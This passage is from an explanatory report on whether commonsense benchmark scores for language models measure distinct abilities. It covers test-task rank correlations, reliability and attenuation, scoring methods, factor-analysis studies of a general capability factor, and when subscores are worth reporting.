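| | False Beliefs | about 192 | Keep track of what a character wrongly believes |
| Pragmatic | Indirect Requests | about 64 | Notice that "It's cold in here" can be a request |
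| | Presupposition | about 201 | Infer from "Ana stopped smoking" that she used to smoke |
| | Implicature | about 121 | Infer from "Some guests left" that others stayed |
| Event and physical | TimeDial | 60 | Fill in a missing time in a conversation |
| | TRIP | about 100 | Choose which of two stories could really happen |

Gevers and Daelemans matched Social IQA with the social tasks, and HellaSwag and Physical IQA with the event and physical ones. They considered all four tests relevant to the pragmatic tasks, which deal with what people convey without saying it outright, because a listener may need any kind of common sense to work that out.

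The groups are coarser than the five types in Com2Sense. Time and physical objects share a group, and causal and comparison reasoning have no group, so the study mostly compares social common sense with everything else.

### Matched and mismatched pairs

People often use test scores to choose the best model, so Gevers and Daelemans compared rankings. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which for rankings without ties is

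ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is how many places a model moves between the two rankings. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a task. Four of them move by one place, so the squares add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

The significant positive correlations were mostly with False Beliefs and TRIP, and to a lesser extent with SARC7. Averaged over all the tasks, test scores correlated less strongly with tasks of the same type than with tasks of a different type. We would expect the opposite if the types were distinct abilities.

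This overall comparison is weaker evidence against the labels than it seems, because the matched pairs include more of the tasks that are hard to predict. The four original tests and eight tasks make 19 matched pairs and 13 mismatched ones, going by the paper's description. Twelve of the matched pairs involve pragmatic tasks, which the tests mostly predicted badly. False Beliefs and TRIP appear in three matched pairs and five mismatched ones.

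If every test, whatever its subject, correlated 0.7 with False Beliefs and TRIP and 0.1 with everything else, the average correlation would be about 0.2 for matched pairs and 0.33 for mismatched ones. Matching would appear to lower the correlation even though it had no effect.

Gevers and Daelemans also held the tasks fixed and compared the tests, which is a fairer comparison. Social IQA predicted social tasks better than it predicted other tasks, but it predicted the social tasks no better than the non-social tests did. The second result is the more serious problem for treating a Social IQA score as a measure of social ability in particular. The event and physical group showed the clearest match between tests and tasks, though not on every measure.

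The tests could differ only a little in how well they predicted other tasks, because the models ranked in nearly the same order on each test. The average correlation among the four original tests was about 0.92, after converting back from the scale on which the paper averages correlations. If two tests correlate at 0.92, their correlations with any third task can differ by at most √(2 × (1 − 0.92)), or 0.4, and usually differ by much less.

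The choice of models may account for much of that agreement. Nine of the 23 were Pythia and OPT models from 2022 and 2023 that had not been trained to follow instructions. The other 14 were newer and had that training. If two tests both ranked all 14 newer models above the nine older ones, but ordered the models within each group at random, their rankings would still have an expected correlation of 0.72.

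### Removing size, family and control scores

Bigger or newer models tend to do better at almost everything. Gevers and Daelemans used partial correlation to test whether commonsense tests predict the tasks for any other reason. They predicted each model's rank on a test and on a task from its size, family and control scores, then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted ranks.

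With only one thing to remove, the formula is

partial correlation = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏 *r*ᵧ𝓏) / √((1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²))

Here *x* is the test, *y* is the task and *z* is the control. If a social test and a social task correlate 0.7 with each other, and each correlates 0.8 with the control score, the partial correlation is (0.7 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0.17. Whatever the control measures would then account for most of the correlation between the test and the task.

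No partial correlation in the study remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Without this correction, about three of the 64 pairs of test and task would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, even if none were related.

But with only 23 models, this analysis can't rule out much. After the adjustment for size, six model families and control scores, a partial correlation must reach roughly 0.5 to be significant on its own, or about 0.75 if it is the only strong one among 64. Some estimates stayed large, especially the one between HellaSwag and TRIP, so some tests may still measure a distinct ability.

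The adjustment can also remove too much or too little. If one company's training data made all its models better at physical reasoning, removing family differences would also remove part of the ability under study. One of the controls, GPQA Diamond, has graduate-level science questions, and the smallest models in the study, with about a billion parameters, probably did little better than guess on it. Adjusting for a score that is mostly noise can't remove much general ability, and what remains could be mistaken for common sense.

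### Predicting a family left out of the calculation

Gevers and Daelemans also tried a more practical check. They fitted a formula to five of the families, used it to predict how each model in the sixth would do on a task, and repeated this for every family. They measured success with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

A perfect prediction gives 1. Predicting the average score for every model gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number.

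For accuracy on False Beliefs, the best formula that included commonsense scores reached an R² of .483, compared with about −.28 for size and control scores alone. More than a third of that .766 gain only brought the formula up to the level of predicting the average. For TRIP, R² rose from about .04 to .451. Presupposition had the next highest R², at .242. For CEI and SARC7, the formulas never did better than predicting the average, and the results for the other three tasks depended on whether the researchers measured accuracy or F1.

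So commonsense scores can provide some information about a new family that its models' sizes and control scores don't. But the formula used an average of the four tests, which mixes social and physical questions, so it can't show whether the social questions were the ones that helped predict False Beliefs.

The tests helped only a little in choosing a model. A model's accuracy rank differed by about six places on average between a test and a task, compared with 7.7 places if 23 models were shuffled at random. Physical IQA had the highest average correlation with the eight tasks, at .379, although only two of them are in the event and physical group. Social IQA's average was .279.

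### What short tasks do to a correlation

Some of the weak correlations may come from tasks with too few questions. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes reliability as the consistency of a result under different random decisions, including the choice of examples. As a number from 0 to 1, reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models. Low reliability weakens a correlation, an effect called attenuation:

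observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the task)

If a test has a reliability of 0.8 and a task has a reliability of 0.5, the expected observed correlation between them is only √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63, even if both measure the same ability. A true correlation of 0.6 would produce an observed correlation of about 0.38.

Gevers and Daelemans don't report reliabilities, but we can estimate them roughly from the number of questions. We assume that models' true scores on a task centre on 50% with a standard deviation of eight points, so about two thirds lie between 42% and 58%.

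| Task | Questions | Estimated reliability | Highest expected correlation with a perfectly reliable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEI | 31 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| TimeDial | 60 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| TRIP | 100 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| False Beliefs | 192 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

These estimates are slightly pessimistic, because all the models answer the same questions and a hard question lowers all their scores together. Even so, the lack of correlation between CEI and Social IQA is weak evidence that the two measure different things. The researchers had removed ambiguous and unclear questions from several tasks, which improved the answer keys but left fewer questions.

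Attenuation doesn't explain the whole pattern. SARC7 has about as many questions as TRIP, yet only TRIP scores could be predicted for an unseen model family. Unreliability also weakens correlations but doesn't reverse them, so it doesn't explain why models with higher commonsense scores did significantly worse on Implicature by F1.

Attenuation alone also cannot make a physical test the better predictor of a social task. If Social IQA's true correlation with CEI were 0.8 and Physical IQA's were 0.4, CEI's low reliability would reduce them to about 0.53 and 0.27, leaving Social IQA ahead. But with only 23 models, the margin of error for a correlation of 0.53 runs from about 0.15 to 0.77, so a real advantage for Social IQA could easily go undetected.

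Researchers could estimate each task's reliability directly by splitting its questions into random halves and correlating the models' scores on the two halves. The code and data are public, so this would need few or no new experiments.

### Why cleaner tests predicted no better

None of the four revisions reliably predicted the tasks better than its original. In the clearest difference that Gevers and Daelemans found, the original was the better predictor. WinoGrande scores had a correlation of .883 with False Beliefs scores, compared with .351 for its revision, WinoWhat.

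For Social IQA, a likely reason is that the bad questions lowered every model's score. In tests by Mousavi and colleagues, removing those questions raised GPT-3 from 56% to 63% and GPT-4 from 81% to 90%, which implies that GPT-3 had answered about 39% of the rejected questions correctly and GPT-4 about 60%. GPT-4 was well ahead on both versions. Removing the bad questions therefore adds little for a developer who only wants to rank models, but the clean version is a better measure of ability, since a model that gets 81% on the full set may have far fewer real gaps than its 19% error rate suggests.

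*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice tests, found that questions with shortcuts or writing flaws distinguished strong models from weak ones better than other questions did. Stronger models may be better at exploiting shortcuts or at guessing what a badly written question is meant to ask. Either skill could help on another task without having much to do with common sense.

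WinoWhat differs because it changed the ranking, and noise is unlikely to be the main cause. For noise alone to lower the correlation from .883 to .351, WinoWhat would have to be only about 16% as reliable as WinoGrande, which is hard to believe for a test with around 1,000 sentences. WinoWhat probably measures something different from WinoGrande. It isn't necessarily the worse measure of common sense, since the same surface clues may help with both WinoGrande and False Beliefs, which would partly explain why those two agree so well.

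### Shared format and older models

Gevers and Daelemans scored every test and task by the probability the model assigned to each answer option, averaged over the option's length, so the models never had to state an answer. This method has the advantage of giving the same result every time, regardless of the wording of the instructions. Chizhov and colleagues cite a finding that one model's HellaSwag score ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the instructions.

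But the scoring method can change which model scores higher. When Chizhov and colleagues scored HellaSwag by probability, OLMo 2 32B, an open model, beat Qwen 2.5 32B by 87% to 84%. When the models were given all four endings and picked one, Qwen won by 92% to 86%. Probability scoring also tends to favour longer endings, even after averaging. Llama 3.2 1B got 72% right when the correct ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong one was.

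The scoring also differed between tasks. CEI, SARC7, Implicature and Presupposition reuse the same few answers, and a model may find "happy" more probable than "resentful" whatever the question. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted from each answer's log probability the log probability the model assigned to it when "N/A" replaced the question. False Beliefs and TRIP did not need this adjustment, so their scoring was closer to that of the commonsense tests. The tests also predicted these two tasks best. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that these tasks may be closer to the tests in format as well as in subject.

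In one pair of stories from *Tiered Reasoning for Intuitive Physics* (TRIP), by Storks, Gao and colleagues (2021), Ann unplugs the telephone and later either writes in a book or hears the telephone ring. The models of the time picked the possible story in up to 78% of cases, but in at most 11% they also identified the two conflicting sentences and the physical change behind the conflict, which in this example is the loss of power. If newer models also choose correctly without tracking the telephone's power, HellaSwag's link with TRIP may come from a shared skill at spotting the more natural text. Storks and colleagues guarded against the simplest form of this shortcut by requiring every sentence to be plausible on its own.

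False-belief questions have a similar problem. In a well-known version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, without looking inside, expects chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 answered the standard puzzles correctly but often failed after a small change, such as making the bag transparent. A model that has learned the usual answer can score well without working out what the character knows.

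The newest models in the study date from 2024, and the largest has 72 billion parameters. Stronger models may differ from one another in other ways. They may also get so many of these questions right that a handful of debatable answers determines their ranking, which would then predict very little.

Researchers could separate the effects of subject and format by writing both social and physical questions in two formats, such as a choice between endings and a request for advice that a model answers in its own words. If social commonsense is a distinct ability, models' social scores in one format should predict their social scores in the other better than their physical scores do. If scores instead correlate mainly by format, a low social score on a multiple-choice test may reflect difficulty with multiple choice more than difficulty with social reasoning.

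## One general ability or several: what correlations among tests show

Gevers and Daelemans compared four commonsense tests, which ranked 23 models in nearly the same order, although one is about people and another about household objects. Tests of much more varied subjects also tend to rank models similarly. In Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks, the median rank correlation is 0.79 between two tests from the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between two tests from different categories.

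If scores on almost any test predict scores on almost any other, a low social score may add little to what a low total already shows. Researchers use factor analysis to estimate how many separate quantities it takes to explain a set of scores.

### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many scores. Here are some invented scores for five models:

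| Model | Physical | Temporal | Social | Social, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 50 | 55 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 55 | 75 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 75 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 65 | 70 | 85 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 85 | 50 |

In the first three columns, models that do well on one test do well on all three. The correlations range from 0.84 to 0.97, and a single factor explains about 95% of the variation. The last column reorders the social scores, which makes their correlation with the physical scores zero. When this column replaces the original social scores, one factor for physical and temporal ability explains about two thirds of the variation, and a second factor for social ability explains nearly all the rest.

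If every pair among *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the largest factor's share of the variation is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

For ten tests that all correlate at 0.72, the formula gives 75%. This is the portion of all the variation in the scores that the first principal component explains. Other forms of factor analysis count only the variation that tests share, so percentages from different studies often aren't comparable.

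Deciding how many factors to keep takes some judgement. A factor's eigenvalue is the amount of variation it explains, counting each test's variation as one unit. The large factor in the example has an eigenvalue of 2.84 out of a possible 3. Under Kaiser's rule, researchers keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Under parallel analysis, which is usually stricter, they keep only factors larger than those that random numbers would produce in a table of the same size.

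### Three factors in 2023

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public benchmark. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together, the factors explained 82% of the variation.

HellaSwag and OpenBookQA, two tests of everyday knowledge, had loadings of 0.88 and 0.80 on the comprehension factor and close to zero on the reasoning factor. A loading measures how strongly a test depends on a factor. A set of school mathematics problems had a loading of 0.96 on reasoning. Among those models, a low HellaSwag score was therefore a sign of poor comprehension more than of poor reasoning.

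The three factors were correlated, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning. The statistical model also fitted the data poorly, probably because the study covered so few AI models, 17 of them from just two companies. A second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, grouped the tasks in much the same way. But the tasks did not include a set of separate physical, social and temporal tests, so the study could not have found factors for those types even if they existed.

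### One large factor in most later studies

Most later studies found one dominant factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac used a public leaderboard from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They first tried factors modelled on human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but these did not fit the data acceptably. They settled on a general factor plus a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor in Hugging Face data.

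Three studies include newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor across ten widely used benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found one factor in a much smaller set of well-known models. In the most current analysis, *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, and parallel analysis again kept one factor.

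Other studies needed more factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight, including one labelled "social and ethical judgment", and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) kept five. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures and preferred one in which each answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to the benchmark.

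| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Three factors, 82% of all variation together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | A general factor with 66% of the variation, plus a narrower one |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Eight factors |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of one benchmark | Five factors, the largest with 72% of shared variation |
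| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 benchmarks | A general factor, plus one for each benchmark |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | One factor, 90% of all variation |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor, 75% of all variation |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | One factor, 79% of all variation |

These studies aren't fully independent replications. Ilić and Gignac, Kearns, and Hardy and colleagues all used Hugging Face's leaderboard, and two of the 2026 studies used data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Zhu's 96 cases also include some models more than once, at different reasoning settings.

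The number of factors depends partly on the rule for keeping them. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps factors with eigenvalues above 1, along with a target of 85% of the variation. With 60 models and 44 unrelated tasks, chance alone would typically produce a largest eigenvalue of about 3, so a threshold of 1 could let in a lot of noise. They report that their factors were stable when they changed the tasks and models, which is somewhat reassuring.

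None of these studies tested the five types in Com2Sense against one another. Kearns comes closest, because the benchmark has several parts that involve time or causes. One version of the analysis put two tasks that a test designer would label temporal under different factors. It grouped a task about dates with counting objects and reading tables, and a task about sequences of events with tracking shuffled objects. It grouped causal judgement with recognising sarcasm. Each factor began to rise at a larger model size than the one before, so the factors may reflect difficulty more than subject matter.

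In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest component explains about half the variation in benchmark scores. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday life, has a weight of 0.27 on that component, compared with 0.28 for a set of competition mathematics problems and 0.29 for a coding test. This suggests that SimpleBench scores track general progress about as closely as mathematics and coding scores do.

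### Why a factor need not be a mechanism

Shoe size, height and vocabulary all increase as children age, so a factor analysis of the three would find one large factor. That factor would not be evidence that a single part of the child produces all three. Krakauer similarly distinguishes a general factor, which is a statistical summary, from a general ability that causes the scores.

Differences in release date can make models' test scores correlate, just as differences in age can for people. Suppose models from 2023 average 50% on each of five tests and models from 2026 average 80%, with equal numbers from each year. Among models from the same year, scores on different tests are unrelated and have a standard deviation of five points. Across all the models, every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.9, and one factor explains 92% of the variation. But a developer choosing between two 2026 models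 could not use their scores on one test to predict which would do better on another.

In real scores, date and model size seem to explain part of the general factor, but a substantial part remains. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the largest factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu's fell from 74.5% to 59.6% of shared variation, although the uncertainty range included no fall at all. Kearns adjusted for model size instead, and the average correlation dropped from 0.64 to 0.48. As in Gevers and Daelemans's study, such adjustments may also remove some real ability.

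Kearns argues that the general factor is a stand-in for model size. When the analysis included size and rescaled the scores to allow for S-shaped growth, the dominant factor split into two, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. But rescaling alone produced almost the same split (41% and 37%), so the result doesn't show that accounting for size makes the general factor disappear. When Zhu rescaled the 2026 data in a similar way, the largest factor's share rose to 92%.

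A general factor can also come from many small skills. If each test draws equally on 80 of 100 independent skills, chosen at random, two tests will share 64 skills on average. This gives a correlation of 64/80, or 0.8, even though no skill is general. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed this kind of explanation for human test scores early in the twentieth century.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want them all and developers train them all at once. If a model is weak in one type of common sense, better general training would fix it in the deep world, while in the contingent world someone would have to supply the right training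 for that type.

Another problem is that many entries on the Hugging Face leaderboard are adapted or merged versions of a few base models, as Hardy and colleagues point out. If 100 entries descend from one model that happens to be good at both physical and social questions, they provide much less evidence of a link between the two than 100 independently trained models would.

High scores can also hide separate abilities. Two models may differ widely in social understanding yet both score 99% on an easy social test. The remaining variation is then mostly noise, so factor analysis might separate the test from the others as if it measured a distinct ability, when it has just become too easy for the models.

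### Apparent trade-offs between abilities

Krakauer also removed the largest factor from the five tests and found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24. Krakauer took this as evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor. But removing the factor makes a negative average almost inevitable. If all the tests have about equal weight, each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. With *k* tests, the expected average correlation is −1/(*k* − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests.

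The same thing happens when someone subtracts a model's total from its scores by type. Social and physical common sense may appear to trade off even if neither interferes with the other. The pattern in the remaining differences can still be informative. For instance, Krakauer found that competition mathematics and graduate-level science remained positively correlated at 0.59, a result not forced by the arithmetic.

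In Krakauer's figures for separate periods, the largest factor's share on four tests fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards. This drop is weak evidence that abilities have begun to separate, because the later figure comes from only four models, and four unrelated tests given to four models would produce a share of roughly 60% by chance.

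### Training that affects abilities differently

Better evidence for separate abilities comes from training that improves one and leaves another unchanged or makes it worse. Hardy and colleagues estimated how different kinds of training related to each benchmark's specific factor, after adjusting for model size and who submitted the model. Models set up to follow instructions in a chat format scored 1.82 units higher on the factor for an instruction-following test and 1.03 units lower on the factor for a test of "soft reasoning". Only the first estimate was very stable. Burnell and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that instruction-trained models tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling.

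Different people trained the models in these comparisons, so other differences between the models could explain the results. The comparisons also don't cover physical or social common sense. Singh and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the question, training DeBERTa on only causal or only comparison sentences. This controlled the training, but a difference in wording could explain the result.

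Epoch AI's second component is another sign that developers' choices matter. Models score high on it if they are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and low if they have the opposite profile. The top five models were all versions of Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and this hadn't made its models exceptional at mathematics. The component was only borderline significant.

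Hardy and colleagues also checked whether answers group together by benchmark. They assigned questions to benchmarks at random and refitted their statistical models. The more flexible models still fitted well, so a good fit alone is poor evidence that a benchmark's questions measure one distinct thing. Researchers could run the same check on a test with five types of common sense. If five random groups of questions explained the answers as well as the five types did, the labels would have little statistical support.

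More directly, researchers could switch off parts of a model and look for some whose loss lowers its score on social questions but not on physical ones, and others whose loss does the opposite. Finding both would be much stronger evidence of separate abilities than any correlation, because a difference in difficulty between the two kinds of question could explain one effect but not easily both.

### When a subscore is worth reporting

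Test designers can decide whether to publish subscores without settling what causes the general factor. They can check whether, for example, the social subscore estimates a model's social ability better than the total score does. The total may be more accurate, even though most of its questions aren't social, because it has many more questions and so less random error.

Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed a way to answer this for educational tests. The subscore is the better estimate if

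reliability of subscore > (correlation between true subscore and true total)² × reliability of total

Reliability runs from 0 to 1. A true score is the score a model would get without random error. Each side of the rule is the proportion by which an estimate reduces the average squared error, compared with guessing the average score for every model.

Suppose the subscore's reliability is 0.70 and the total's is 0.92. If the true correlation is 0.95, the right side is 0.9025 × 0.92, or 0.83. Since this is more than 0.70, the total estimates the model's social ability better than the social subscore does. If the correlation is 0.80, the right side is 0.64 × 0.92, or 0.59, so the subscore is the better estimate. The two are equally good at a correlation of about 0.87. *Module 38 Subscores III Predicting Subscore Value* (2025), a teaching module on test design, expresses the comparison as a ratio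 that is above one when the subscore is the better estimate. The ratio is 0.84 in the first case and 1.19 in the second.

Adding questions helps, but slowly. If the designers tripled the length of the whole test, reliability would be about 0.875 for the subscore and 0.97 for the total, by the standard formula. With a true correlation of 0.95, the right side of the rule would be 0.877, so the two estimates would be almost equally good.

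We can apply the rule roughly to tests of different sizes by assuming, as in the earlier reliability estimates, that models' true scores centre on 50% with a standard deviation of eight points.

| Questions in the type | Questions in the whole test | The subscore is better if its true correlation with the total is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (as in BrainBench) | 100 | 0.40 |
| 400 (about the average in EWoK) | 4,374 | 0.96 |

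A type with 400 questions could justify a separate score even if it was closely related to the total, while a type with five would have to test almost a different subject from the rest of the test. These figures depend on the models as well as the questions. Among models released in the same month, true scores vary less, which lowers reliability, but the correlation between a type and the total may also be lower.

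Designers can combine the subscore and the total, an option Haberman also considered. This can pull an unreliable subscore towards the value that the total predicts, which usually reduces error. But it could hide what a developer is looking for, such as an unusual model with a high total and poor social understanding.

Passing Haberman's rule also doesn't prove that a subscore measures the ability it is named for. Com2Sense's temporal score could pass because so many of its sentences contain numbers, in which case it would add reliable information about number skills despite being labeled temporal.

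### From scores to general reasoning

People sometimes infer from a high total that a model has a general ability to reason, and the strong correlations give this inference some support. Zhu used the average of the other eleven benchmarks to predict scores on each of four tests of paid or practical work, and that average alone explained 77% of the variation. Whatever the cause of the correlations, a model with a high total will therefore probably do well on a new test of a similar kind.

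The inference is much weaker for tasks unlike anything in the model's training. A model could get a high total because developers trained it on each subject separately, and it might then fail on a subject they left out. Epoch AI suggests finding a test of something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it.

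Zhu's results also show that other factors can carry information even when one dominates. Predictions from three factors explained 81% of the variation in the four work tests, compared with 77% for the simple average, although the simple average did better with another family of prediction methods. The work tests didn't form a separate factor. A type of common sense could likewise carry some extra information without forming one.

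Conversely, a low score on one type doesn't show that a model lacks general reasoning, because a general ability doesn't imply equal scores. Suppose true scores on each of five types correlate 0.9 with the total and have a standard deviation of eight points. The weakest type will typically be about four points below what the total predicts, even with no measurement error. People have uneven profiles as well, and we don't usually conclude from one weak area that a person can't reason.

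A low score on one type of question is better evidence that a model's reasoning depends on the subject when the questions supply the facts and require the same inference in each subject. For example, one question could state that red valves stick unless someone oils them, and that nobody has oiled a certain red valve. Another could state that guests from the north take offence unless the host greets them first, and that the host hasn't greeted a certain northern guest. If a model reliably got questions like the first right and questions like the second wrong, missing facts couldn't explain the difference, and its reasoning would seem to depend on the subject. If it got both kinds right but still did badly on ordinary social questions, it would more likely lack facts about people or fail to recall them.
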